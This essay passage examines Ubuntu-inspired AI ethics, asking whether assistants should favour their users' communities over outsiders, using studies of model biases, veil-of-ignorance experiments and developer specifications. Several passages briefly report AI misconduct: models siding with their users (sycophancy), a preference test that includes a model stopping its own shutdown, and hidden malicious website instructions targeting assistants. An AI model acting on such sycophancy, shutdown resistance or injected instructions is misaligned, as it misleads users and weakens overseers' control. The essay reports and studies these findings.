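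In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) give the clearest definition of a community, as a group of people linked by social ties. These may come from living in the same place, from religious or ethnic identity, or from "shared practices of solidarity and responsiveness". They want developers to earn trust by working with communities over many years. Their design principles are communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and openness about how a system works.

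On this definition, the farm worker could belong to several communities. She might share a church or a row of cottages with some of the people who designed the chatbot, and her workmates may already look after her when she is ill. But the definition also includes ethnic identity, so a project that recruited its partners by ethnicity would fit it. Amugongo and colleagues also hold that everyone has a dignity others must respect, however limited their capacity to reason. Together, these ideas suggest that members help to shape a system and everyone is entitled to respectful treatment from it. That division is sensible, but the weak point of my reconstruction is that respect could mean giving someone an appointment or only refusing them politely.

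In *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* (2026), by Mpho Primus, the community is Africa and its public institutions, and the outsiders are the global firms that build most of the AI systems Africans use. Primus builds on the work of Gwagwa and colleagues. She also draws on a United Nations report warning that AI could widen the gap between countries, because those with reliable electricity, computing power and skilled workers will gain first. She wants African governments to bargain with these firms for better terms, not to refuse foreign technology.

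Her Ubuntu AI Scorecard is meant to help them do this by rating partnerships on ownership, skills, data sovereignty, governance, and social and economic impact. A firm would score well if it trained local engineers and badly if it just collected data and left.

Favouring one's own looks most reasonable here because the insiders are the weaker party. Even a strict impartialist could support a scorecard that helps poor countries bargain with rich companies. But if a stronger party used the same scorecard, such as South Africa bargaining with a small Malawian firm, the case for putting South African institutions first would be much weaker. Primus's article does not discuss bargaining between African countries. Primus's criteria also do not obviously help the farm worker. The province could own its chatbot, train its own staff, keep all the data at home and still refuse to book the farm worker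 in, unless whoever filled in the scorecard counted her under social impact.

### Does Ubuntu change the analysis?

*Beyond a buzzword* (2025), an Afrika Techno Policy essay republished by the University of Cape Town, criticizes a pattern across this literature. Writers list ethical problems with AI, such as bias or the exclusion of African voices, and present Ubuntu as an alternative based on interdependence. They praise care, harmony and shared responsibility, but do not explain what anybody should do differently. Nyamnjoh (2025), a researcher at the university's EthicsLab, likewise warned in a talk that uncritical use of Ubuntu risks tokenism.

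The complaint that Ubuntu-based proposals don't depend on Ubuntu is fair to only some of them. Most of what Gwagwa and colleagues recommend could be justified without Ubuntu, since ordinary fairness is reason enough to give Africans a say in technology that uses their minerals and data. A development economist who had never heard of Ubuntu could also use Primus's scorecard. But Van Norren's rule about privacy would lose its support without Ubuntu, because it depends on the idea that members of a group owe one another openness. A recommendation that other theories also support may still be right.

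*Beyond a buzzword* itself describes some exceptions, one of which concerns consent. If a man uploads his genetic data, he also reveals something about his cousins, so his permission alone does not settle whether a company may use it. A relational view of privacy gives the cousins a say. The same reasoning applies equally to people he has never met, if the data helps a company draw conclusions about them.

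Another exception is the work of Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who write about the mines that supply AI hardware and the dumps where it ends up. These sites often displace or harm women who farm nearby and may never use an AI system. Mensah and van Wynsberghe see this as a breach of solidarity between regions, peoples and generations. They also criticise patriarchal versions of Ubuntu, which can marginalise women within their own communities. The essay praises this argument but says it includes little about procedure.

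The farmers beside the dump are complete outsiders, since they share no language, country or project with most of the people who use the hardware. Ubuntu's obligations are most demanding here. The farmers are also African, as outsiders are in most of these proposals, where rich countries and global firms are the insiders and Africans seek to be included. That is the natural starting point given the history, but it means hardly anyone has asked what an African community with its own AI system owes to the people outside it.

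*The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (Africa Is a Country, 2026) compares eight ways of talking about AI in Africa. It finds that talk of Ubuntu can become a moral vocabulary that does not change who controls infrastructure and capital. Control also matters to the farm worker, because whoever decides which documents the chatbot accepts has more influence over her treatment than any definition of community does.

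Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that Ubuntu can guide AI. He argues that it is too vague for developers to build from and less African than its supporters claim. He examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. None mentions Ubuntu, and only Benin's includes similar values, such as solidarity and peace. He also cites xenophobic attacks on migrants in South Africa as a sign that people there do not widely live by Ubuntu.

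Yilma is right that "a person is a person through others" doesn't tell an engineer what to build. He also discusses a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which lists Ubuntu beside freedom from discrimination and freedom from domination by another people. He objects that these freedoms are not uniquely African, but this matters less for outsiders, because a ban on discrimination protects the farm worker just as well if other cultures have one too. The resolution also defines Ubuntu in a footnote as "the shared humanity that connects all of us to each other", which is broad enough to include outsiders.

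He also points out that the word "African" can itself make some people outsiders. Metz uses "African ethics" for beliefs common among black peoples south of the Sahara, and leaves out the Arab north. That is a reasonable way to define a field of study, but if the African Union based rules for its fifty-five members on that field, Egyptians and Tunisians would have to live under an ethic that its leading theorist does not attribute to them.

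### A therapy assistant and a student test

Developers have also begun to build systems around Ubuntu. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for South Africans with anxiety or depression. The team took two standard techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy, behavioural activation (doing things that tend to lift one's mood) and cognitive restructuring (questioning unhelpful thoughts), and recast them in terms of communal well-being, spiritual grounding and interconnectedness. They then trained a language model on dialogues they had rewritten in simpler language with this outlook.

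The assistant may greet a client with "Sawubona", address an older woman as "Mama", and refer to the Bible or to ancestors. Forane and colleagues evaluated it on case studies prepared with experts. They measured conversation quality with UniEval, an automatic tool, and assessed how reliably the assistant used the therapy techniques and how well it fitted the culture and language. Clinical psychologists reviewed the work, but the team had not yet tested the assistant live with patients.

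Success therefore means a good conversation, sound technique and cultural fit. These are sensible criteria for a prototype, but none of them concerns people outside the conversation. For example, a client who lost his job when a factory closed might say that foreigners have ruined his life. One version of the assistant might remind him that his neighbours stand with him and suggest he attend a community meeting. Another might do the same, but also ask whether the Somali shopkeeper on his street had anything to do with the factory closing. Both could be warm, fluent and recognisably Zulu in manner. The second is better therapy because it questions a thought that is probably false, and the measure of technique might reflect that. But the evaluation would not penalise the first version for leaving the client angrier at the shopkeeper.

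The shopkeeper might also be depressed. Forane and colleagues accept that a single app cannot suit every culture, so they are not at fault for building one that suits some South Africans. Still, a Muslim who found Bible verses and references to ancestors in the app might conclude that the therapy was meant for someone else. If a public clinic offered no alternative, the cultural content that suited most patients would make it harder for him to get help.

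In the spring of 2026, a student project put five moral dilemmas to four general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, first without mentioning Ubuntu and then naming it. The project scored the answers on seven dimensions, including relational inclusion, dignity and reciprocity. When Ubuntu wasn't mentioned, all four models reasoned in what the project called a Western individualist way. When it was named, DeepSeek scored 57 out of 70 and Claude 56, while GPT and Gemini each scored 32. The gaps were widest on reciprocity and relational inclusion.

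Five dilemmas are a very small sample, and a model can gain points by using the right vocabulary once the prompt specifies which ethic to apply. The comparison between companies is also uneven because Gemini Flash is a lighter model than Claude Opus.

The bigger problem for outsiders is that a model could score well without considering them. It could do well on reciprocity by paying attention to people who can return a favour, and the farm worker may not be one of them. Relational inclusion might mean bringing a user's aunts and cousins into a decision or considering a stranger's interests. A score of 57 could result from either, so it cannot show whether naming Ubuntu made DeepSeek more welcoming to outsiders or more clannish.

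### How models trade off lives

Researchers can find out more directly whose interests a model puts first by making it choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used many such choices to estimate how much models value different outcomes, including the survival of people from different countries.

The method treats each outcome as having an average utility, written μ, and some random variation around it, σ. If a model has to choose between outcomes *x* and *y*, the chance that it picks *x* is

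P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the distance between two utilities into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. If the average for *x* is higher by 1 and the square root is 1, the model picks *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fit μ and σ to the model's actual choices.

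To compare lives, *Utility Engineering* varies the number of people saved, *N*, and fits a curve for each country, on which utility rises with the logarithm of *N*. Suppose the curve is ln *N* for country A and ln *N* + 0.7 for country B. Saving one person from B then has a utility of 0.7, about the same as saving two people from A (ln 2 ≈ 0.7). The model therefore trades about two lives in A for one in B, a ratio the paper calls an exchange rate.

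On this measure, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. *Utility Engineering* reasonably calls such biases morally concerning. But they are not quite the favouritism that partialists defend, because OpenAI, which made GPT-4o, is American, and the model did not favour American lives.

GPT-4o's fixed ranking of countries puts Americans last whoever is asking, whereas an assistant loyal to its users would put Americans first for an American and Pakistanis first for a Pakistani. Both sides of the argument about partiality can condemn this bias. None of the partial readings of Ubuntu supports it, since GPT-4o has no ties of its own to Pakistan, and Wiredu would reject it as well.

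Later work suggests caution about such rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) lists the outcomes that a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, rated highest and lowest. Among the outcomes involving nationality, the highest were saving 60 people from Bangladesh or Yemen (1.46 each) and 60 from Sudan (1.43). The lowest were saving one person from Saudi Arabia or Russia (−1.43 each) and one from the Maldives (−1.36).

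The top three outcomes each save sixty people and the bottom three each save one, so much of the difference may reflect a preference for saving more lives rather than a preference for Bangladeshis over Russians. Comparisons between equal numbers of people are more informative. For religion, the model rated saving 1,000 Hindus at 2.32, 1,000 Jews at 2.00 and 1,000 Christians at 1.94. Each group has the same number of people, so the gap must come from something about the groups or from how the model responds to their names.

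The paper is about preferences that do not carry over into behaviour. A model that picks Hindus over Christians on a questionnaire might still give a Christian's tax return the same care as a Hindu's, and a model whose answers favour no group might do worse work for some people without this showing up on any questionnaire.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which a company deploys a model also changes how the model ranks countries. It extends the test to 50 outcomes in six areas, one of which is about the model itself and includes stopping its own shutdown. Adding 5 to every utility would leave all the predicted choices the same, so scores from two contexts can't be compared without a common reference point. The paper therefore sets the utility of "no change" at zero in each context. Since the rankings change with context, a test of a model as a general assistant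 gives the province weak evidence of how it will treat a Malawian when it works as a clinic's receptionist.

### Stereotypes about who belongs

A model can also treat people as outsiders without choosing between them. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to finish two short stories, one about a person getting out of bed and one about a person collecting a school certificate. They changed only the name and pronouns, using twelve names that suggest different South African groups. Each chatbot received both stories with every name, which made 96 prompts. Another 16 prompts asked about development, half of them about African countries in particular.

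McKenna and Tshuma found that black characters tended to face hardship, while white characters pursued their own plans. A story about "Nompilo Tshuma" was set in a poor area and driven by her family's sacrifices. A character named "Schalk", an Afrikaans man's name, received a bursary and had an engineering society to join. Female characters also tended to have rich inner lives, while male characters had plans.

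The two researchers acknowledge that their study is small and call their findings suggestive. Each chatbot completed each story only once per name, and language models give different answers to the same prompt, so a single story about Schalk proves little. The pattern across many stories is more persuasive.

It also points to a risk for AI based on Ubuntu. If a model already associates black characters with family duty and white ones with personal ambition, a developer may strengthen that association by asking it to respect communal values. Nompilo might ask about a job in another city and hear about her obligations to her mother, while Schalk asks the same question and hears about the salary. McKenna and Tshuma argue that stories of this kind do not capture African personhood because they show communal life from a Western individualist perspective. An assistant that applied Ubuntu only to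 people with Zulu names would treat a moral theory as an ethnic trait.

A model may also be wrong about what a community values. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, asked language models to estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the answers with survey data from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped non-Western ones, especially in the Middle East. If a system is supposed to take its purpose from a community's beliefs, as in Mhlambi's interview, errors like these could lead it to overestimate the community's hostility or hospitality to foreigners.

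### What nobody in these studies measured

None of these tests measures how much extra weight a model gives to its user's own people, or whether naming Ubuntu changes that weight. The studies of lives compare nationalities but include no user who belongs to one of them. The therapy assistant's evaluation includes no third party. The student project did name Ubuntu, but it scored how well the answers matched the ethic.

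The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could give a model the role of a woman's assistant, ask it to allocate one clinic appointment, and state on a common scale how much each person would gain.

| Choice | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A stranger gets the appointment, or it goes unused | Whether the stranger counts at all |
| The user's sister or a stranger, with equal gains | Whether the model favours the user's family |
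| The same, with the stranger's gain rising step by step | How much weight the sister gets |
| The same, but the model works for the clinic | Whether it drops the favouritism in a public job |

Suppose the sister would gain 2, and the model switches to the stranger once the stranger would gain more than 6. The sister's interests then have a weight of 3. The researcher would repeat the whole series with an instruction to follow Ubuntu. A switch at 10 would raise the weight to 5, meaning that Ubuntu had made the model more parochial, while a switch at 3 would lower it to 1.5. The result might depend on the wording, so the researcher could also try one instruction that describes Ubuntu as shared humanity and another that mentions family and community.

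To make the results easier to trust, the researcher should present each choice in both orders, because models sometimes prefer whichever option comes first. Near the switching point, where a model picks each person about half the time, 100 independent runs would estimate the percentage with a standard error of about 5 points, while a single run would give almost no information. The researcher should also change who the user is, to distinguish loyalty to users from bias about people. A loyal model would favour the stranger just as strongly when it is the stranger's assistant, while a biased one would favour the same person whoever asks.

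A questionnaire would not show whether models act the way they answer. A better test would give the assistant a working copy of a booking system, with one free appointment and a waiting list, and let it act. In some runs, the farm worker could be on the list. In others, she could appear only in a note from a nurse, which the assistant would have to open before it could take her into account.

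## Ubuntu compared with impartial rules for AI

A developer worried about parochial AI could build an assistant that follows only impartial rules. Three common kinds of rule are to maximise welfare, to follow the principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society, and to respect everyone's human rights. All three protect strangers, but they differ in how much they let a community look after its own members.

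Suppose a village cooperative owns a water tanker, and its AI assistant plans the deliveries during a drought. The village has 200 people. A camp eight kilometres away houses 100 seasonal workers from elsewhere, who have no other water. The tanker can bring 6,000 litres a day, and a person needs about 15 litres a day for drinking, cooking and basic washing. If the assistant considers only members, each villager gets 30 litres and the workers get none.

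### Maximising welfare

An assistant that maximised welfare would weigh a worker's thirst and a villager's equally. A person's first few litres do far more good than the last few, so the assistant would deliver 15 litres to each of the 300 people (4,500 litres in total) before anyone watered a garden. It would send the other 1,500 litres wherever they did the most good. It would consider the fact that the villagers bought the tanker only if this affected welfare, for instance if they would stop maintaining it unless they got something extra.

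From an Ubuntu perspective, this gives the villagers' ties to one another too little importance. It also makes the workers' protection depend on the total gain. Suppose a dairy that supplies thousands of people needed 3,000 litres a day to stay open. The 1,500 spare litres would cover only half of that, and if the total gain were large enough, the assistant would take the rest from the camp and leave it without water. Metz's objection from dignity, that a machine may not sacrifice one person to benefit more people, applies here too.

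The English philosopher William Godwin accepted what this approach implies for families. Cottingham quotes him in *Ethical credentials of partiality* as saying that we should take the place of an impartial spectator "of an angelic nature", who does not share our prejudices. In 1793, Godwin concluded that someone who could rescue only one person from a fire should save Archbishop Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands, rather than his chambermaid, even if she was the rescuer's own mother. Metz's household robot would by default save the mother instead.

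Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives a technical reason why developers might come to favour maximising. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time, which resembles the utilitarian goal of producing as much good as possible. Rights are harder to build in this way because they forbid some acts however much good would result. Developers have since begun to describe their aims to language models in ordinary prose, including absolute prohibitions. This makes rights easier to state, though developers still train these models partly by reinforcement learning.

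### Choosing behind a veil

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose their society's principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, talents or religion, so that nobody could choose a principle because it favoured people like themselves. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out the two principles Rawls thought they would choose. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows inequalities only if positions are open to all on fair terms and the least advantaged benefit most.

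Someone who didn't know whether they would be a villager or a worker would be unlikely to choose the village-only plan. It gives them a two-thirds chance of 30 litres and a one-third chance of none. The average is 20 litres, the same as under equal shares, but having no water is a disaster, far worse than the inconvenience of getting 20 litres instead of 30.

Rawls expected people to choose whatever was best for the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the overall return. Suppose the long drive to the camp cut the day's total to 5,400 litres. Rawls's choosers would still take 18 litres for everyone, while people who cared only about the average number of litres would prefer the village-only plan. If they cared about the average benefit instead, they would probably choose 18 litres for everyone too, because the first litres matter so much to the workers.

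All of this assumes that the workers are behind the veil too, but Rawls designed it for the members of one society. If only the 200 villagers were behind it, none of them would risk turning out to be a worker, and they could choose the village-only plan while being impartial among themselves. Gabriel takes a wider view, suggesting that people behind the veil might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the least well off, which in a global context would mean the world's worst-off people.

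From an Ubuntu perspective, the problem lies with the choosers themselves, whom Rawls describes as "mutually disinterested", meaning that they take no interest in how the others fare. If people become persons through other persons, these choosers seem to lack something they need to choose well. Ramose's objection to theories that start from a separate "I" and "other" also applies to them.

Rawls could reply that he makes the choosers disinterested only to prevent bias. They know they will have families and friends once the veil lifts, so they may well allow people to favour their own families and friends. Wiredu's exchange of places avoids the complaint more directly because it requires sympathy with each person affected.

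*Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could reverse Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls sought impartiality by removing identities, whereas a model represents many identities without living any of them. This seems closer to Wiredu's approach. But models learn some identities much better than others. Zewail and colleagues found that models stereotyped the moral norms of non-Western nations, so a model may be a poor guide to how things look to people in the camp.

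### Experiments with the veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested what people choose for an AI system when they do not know their own position. They ran five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus. The other three were really bots. The players' fields ranged from rich to very poor. An AI assistant could add to the harvest, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. It could help the players who started with the greatest disadvantage, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players in the rich fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the others chose behind the veil.

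In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. If 30 per cent of the informed participants had chosen that principle, about 80 per cent would have chosen it behind the veil. But the study had only 239 participants, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio ran from 2.7 to 37.6. Two larger studies, with about 890 people each, found ratios of 2.6 and 2.2, or roughly 50 per cent behind the veil on the same assumption. One of these used a real-time game.

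The fourth study told participants that the other players were bots, and the ratio was still 4.5. This is odd if people choose the principle out of concern for others. In the fifth, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. The veil then had no significant effect on the choice, although participants behind it still mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. Without the descriptions, their concern for fairness may have been less likely to affect what they chose.

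Weidinger and colleagues also checked whether people stood by their choices by giving each participant a new field after the harvest and asking again. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the worst-off but would now lose by it. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. The veil did not have this effect on participants who had chosen to maximise the harvest and would now lose by it. Among them, 29 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, compared with 33 per cent of those who had known their field.

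Participants' reasons fit this pattern. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness explained about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5 per cent and political views at most 2.5 per cent.

The studies' main limitation on the question of outsiders is that the worst-off player always belonged to the group, and no player had family among the others. The studies show that people are kinder to disadvantaged members of their group when they might be one themselves, but not whether they would apply the veil to people in a camp eight kilometres away. The participants were also all in Britain. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said that earlier studies of the veil had taken place in India, Sweden and the United States, and that they would like to test whether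 their own results held across more cultures.

In a 2025 workshop poster, Dong, Ma and colleagues asked four open models to imagine themselves behind the veil of ignorance and surveyed them about income distribution, social mobility and migration. Answers from some models, such as phi4, tended to favour equality, while answers from others, such as gemma3, favoured maximising the total or taking risks. Because the answers depend on the model, a company can't get neutral principles just by asking one to imagine the veil.

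A model may also be unable to disregard information in its prompt. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 on 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. It varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts, then compared the answers with those the models gave when race and gender were left out.

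For GPT-4.1, the average gap between the two was 3.85 on a log-odds scale. Telling the model to ignore race and gender reduced some of its bias towards particular groups but raised the gap to 4.64. Asking it to estimate what it would have decided without knowing them raised the gap to 9.24. Showing it what a fresh copy of itself had decided from only a redacted version of the case was much more effective.

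Christian and Mazor also found that models largely side with their users. Showing a model a blinded copy's answer greatly reduced this tendency, although in a minority of cases the model overrode the copy in the user's favour.

The cooperative's assistant could use the same method. It could ask a copy of itself to divide 6,000 litres between Group A, with 200 people, and Group B, with 100, without revealing which group owns the tanker. But if owning the tanker gives the villagers some claim to extra water, the copy needs to be told which group owns it. The method therefore suits a public clinic's booking system, which should have no information about family ties, better than it suits an assistant that acts for a particular group.

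### Equal human rights

If everyone has a right to enough water to live on, the assistant must deliver 4,500 litres to the 300 people, and no benefit to the dairy could justify taking the workers' share. That right doesn't cover the other 1,500 litres, so the village may keep them. Of the three approaches, this one gives a community the most freedom to favour its own members.

Gabriel's main argument helps explain the appeal of rights. He thinks developers should not look for the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if they found it, reasonable people would still disagree, and a powerful technology that embodied one doctrine would impose it on everyone who rejected it. This objection applies equally to a utilitarian AI and an Ubuntu AI built for the whole world. Gabriel includes an ethic of mutual recognition, which he compares to Ubuntu, among the reasonable candidates, but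 he does not think any of them should simply prevail over the others.

He proposes looking for fair principles that people with different beliefs could accept, and considers three ways of finding them. One is to build on human rights, which people have justified from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. The second is the veil of ignorance, and the third is social choice, which combines people's views through voting, discussion or some formula.

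Gabriel sees the appeal of aligning each community's AI system with that community's own principles, so that a village that lives by Ubuntu would have an AI that follows Ubuntu, but thinks this can work only up to a point. Some local principles are oppressive, decent groups with different principles still come into conflict, and advanced AI may be hard to divide up by country. If the cooperative's members sincerely believe that their own should come first in everything, an assistant that follows them imposes this belief on the workers. Voting would not help unless the workers could vote too, and Gabriel asks who should be represented.

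Fair procedures can also reflect assumptions from the places where they were developed. *Inequitable access to healthcare in Africa* (Ujewe and van Staden, 2021) examines "accountability for reasonableness", a framework for setting health priorities fairly. Health planners in sub-Saharan Africa adopted it widely, partly because of its success in the United States, before anyone had checked whether it matched the region's ethic of communal responsibility. A procedure that fits that ethic badly could still be fair, but people may be less willing to accept the resulting decisions.

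Human rights also leave gaps. Gabriel points out that rights against harm are widely supported but limited in scope, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have much less support. A right against harm would forbid the village to poison the workers' water but would not require it to provide any. Rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so the cooperative could say that the government owes the workers water. That may be right about who should eventually pay, but it leaves the workers without water in the meantime.

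From Ubuntu's point of view, the larger problem is that rights require so little. The villagers could drop off 15 litres per worker every morning, never speak to the workers, and still satisfy every right on the list. Similarly, a man who violates nobody's rights can still neglect his brother. Most writers on Ubuntu would say that both the villagers and the man have failed at something morally important, even if a court could punish neither of them.

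### Impartial reasons for loyalty

Defenders of partiality often point to cases where it seems right, such as saving your mother before a stranger, or a doctor giving special care to her own patients. Metz thinks his theory explains such judgements better than impartial theories do. In 2017, Christopher Wareham replied that impartial theories can also explain the judgements that are plausible.

Impartial theories can justify partiality indirectly, by giving impartial reasons for a partial habit. Suppose two doctors have 20 patients each, and a patient gains 5 units of benefit from a doctor who knows their history but only 4 from one who doesn't. If each doctor keeps to her own list, the patients gain 200 units in total. If the doctors share all 40 patients and know none of them well, the total is 160. Someone who cares equally about all 40 should therefore want each doctor to favour her own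 patients. Someone who believes in rights could reach the same conclusion because each doctor has accepted responsibility for her patients and they rely on her.

The same reasoning also limits the habit. Suppose the doctors' hospital has one intensive-care bed, and the first doctor's patient would gain 2 units from it while the second doctor's patient would gain 9. Continuity of care is no reason to give the bed to the first patient, so under an impartial theory, the second patient should get it.

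Wareham also argues that accepting partiality without exception has bad consequences when scarce medical resources have to be allocated. If every doctor may push for her own patients when the hospital allocates beds, the beds will tend to go to patients whose doctors are senior or stubborn, and patients without a regular doctor will have nobody to push for them.

Metz limits partiality. He condemns nepotism, and his nursing robot favours a doctor's own patient only against somebody with marginally greater needs. Giving the bed to the first doctor's patient would require a weight above 4.5, which is far from marginal. But Metz also lets the moderate interests of intimates come before the urgent interests of strangers, and this might apply to some decisions about hospital beds.

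Some evidence suggests that people find it hard to stay impartial when allocating scarce treatment. *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases* reports hypothetical choices between COVID-19 patients. When the patients differed in their charitable behaviour, 61.7 per cent of participants chose at random, but only 42.0 per cent did so when one patient had evaded taxes. Participants who behaved cooperatively, for instance by getting vaccinated, tended to favour patients who had done the same. Participants also favoured patients with families or caring roles. An impartialist might defend that last preference, because children depend on their parents, but could hardly defend favouring patients because they resemble oneself.

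Wareham concludes that there are grounds for giving up partiality in principle, since impartial theories can keep the sensible parts of it and avoid the rest. He doesn't see this as a defeat for African medical ethics. He sketches some theories that combine impartiality with elements of African ethics, and thinks others should explore such combinations further. Wiredu's sympathetic impartiality is an example of an African theory that combines them.

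Some defenders of partiality concede part of Wareham's case. *Rethinking benefit sharing in collaborative human genetic research from an Afrocommunitarian perspective*, for example, relies on a partialist theory but accepts that utilitarianism may lead to the same conclusions.

However, the indirect defence of loyalty depends on facts that could change. Gantsho and Wareham (2021) argue that health workers from high-income countries have a moral obligation to work in low- and middle-income ones. If a London doctor would do far more good in rural Malawi, her patients' preference for someone who knows them is a weak reason for her to stay. A partialist would say that her patients still have a claim on her even if she could do more good elsewhere.

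### One thought too many

A partialist can also agree that an impartial theory gives the right answer but object to its reason. The British philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. Suppose he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits people to save their wives in such cases. Williams said that this man has "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that the first reason would be enough.

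A defender of indirect justification can agree. She wants the husband to jump in at once when his wife is drowning, without thinking about the general good, because people with strong attachments make better husbands and quicker rescuers. She thinks people should consider the general good at calmer times, when they discuss which habits to encourage.

This answer is good but incomplete. His wife might later ask whether he should still have saved her if the habit had turned out slightly worse for the world. On the indirect view, the habit would then have lost its justification. Someone who grounds partiality in a shared life can say that her claim on him never depended on the habit's effects on the world.

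Some defenders of partiality have a similar problem. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* describes a variation by the philosopher Simon Keller, in which the husband explains the rescue by saying, "That's my MARRIAGE." Keller thinks the husband should be concerned with the woman herself, and Molefe thought the same about the father and his drowning daughter.

Williams's objection is much weaker when applied to a machine. Nobody expects a water-delivery system to act from love, and an extra step of reasoning takes little computation. The people it passes over also have an interest in hearing its reasons. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a related point about fairness, that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can question it. A worker in the camp can challenge a published rule about who gets how much water much more easily than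 an assistant's bare preference for the villagers.

The objection applies again when a person relies on the machine to decide for him. A husband who stopped on the riverbank to ask his phone whom to save would have had one thought too many.

### What developers say about third parties

Some developers have published rules of this kind. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. The company uses the constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

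Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* distinguishes between "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, and other people whose interests it should take into account. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side "without representing their interests". It should also act like a contractor who builds what the clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". A business's instructions do not excuse significant harm to third parties.

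This lets Claude favor some people when it helps, but requires it to be much closer to impartial about harm. Claude could plan the cooperative's deliveries and bargain with the camp over the price of extra water, but it could not lie to the workers about how much the tanker holds.

Whether Claude could carry out the village-only plan is less clear, because refusing to share water differs from taking it. Anthropic also writes that when users' wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Claude must try to do what is "most beneficial". Taken literally, that seems to mean maximising welfare, which would rule out the plan. But the comparison with a contractor suggests a much weaker duty, since a builder who follows the safety code does not have to house the neighbours. Anthropic lists equal and fair treatment of all individuals among the values Claude should weigh, but it prefers judgement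 to fixed rules in most cases and does not specify how much more weight a user's interests may get than a stranger's.

Another part of the constitution could help outsiders. Because many people send Claude similar messages, Anthropic suggests that it imagine 1,000 users sending the same one and choose its response as a policy. Anthropic uses this exercise mainly to think about misuse, but it would also have helped the widow, because five hundred households' assistants together took away her chance of an appointment, though none of them did her much harm alone.

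OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. For an outsider, it matters a lot whether a protection is a root-level rule or a default. A rule against harming strangers would do little to protect the workers if the cooperative could switch it off.

Third parties also appear in the *Model Spec* as a possible danger to the assistant, for example when a website contains hidden malicious instructions. OpenAI wants the assistant to guard against this by following its chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority. Anthropic similarly tells Claude to treat instructions in a shared document as information. These precautions are sensible, but they only address whose instructions the assistant should follow. If a worker writes to the cooperative that the camp has run out of water and the tanker must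 come at once, the cooperative's assistant has no duty to obey him, but his message is still good evidence that a hundred people are thirsty.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as its document describes. Christian and Mazor found that two other companies' models tend to favour their users, which is a reason to test what assistants do as well as read what their developers intend.

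### Equal protection and limited priority

A compromise could build on Anthropic's distinction between help and harm. An assistant would protect everyone equally from harm, but could give its user's own people a limited amount of extra help.

The protection has to cover urgent needs as well as direct injuries, because otherwise the village-only plan would be acceptable. Both sides have reasons to agree. Metz counts indifference to someone's good as mistreating them, and many believers in human rights think people have a right to water. Partiality could be limited to a weight of 2, so that once urgent needs are met, a stranger's gain would take priority only if it were more than twice as large as an insider's.

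The cooperative's assistant would therefore first deliver 15 litres to each of the 300 people. It would also refuse to help the village dump its waste water beside the camp, however much trouble that saved. After the deliveries, 1,500 litres remain. Suppose this water would bring 40 units of benefit if used on the village's vegetable plots, or 60 if used for washing clothes in the camp. The village's weighted gain is 80, which is more than the camp's 60, so the village may keep the water. If a skin infection then spread through the camp and raised the benefit of washing to 100, the water should go to the camp.

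If the drought got worse and the tanker could bring only 3,000 litres, everyone would get 10 litres and the village would have no priority. Partialists will find this the hardest part to accept, because closeness would no longer affect how much water people get just when they most want to protect their own. A mother could still give some of her 10 litres to her son, but she could not have the assistant take water from a worker's son for him.

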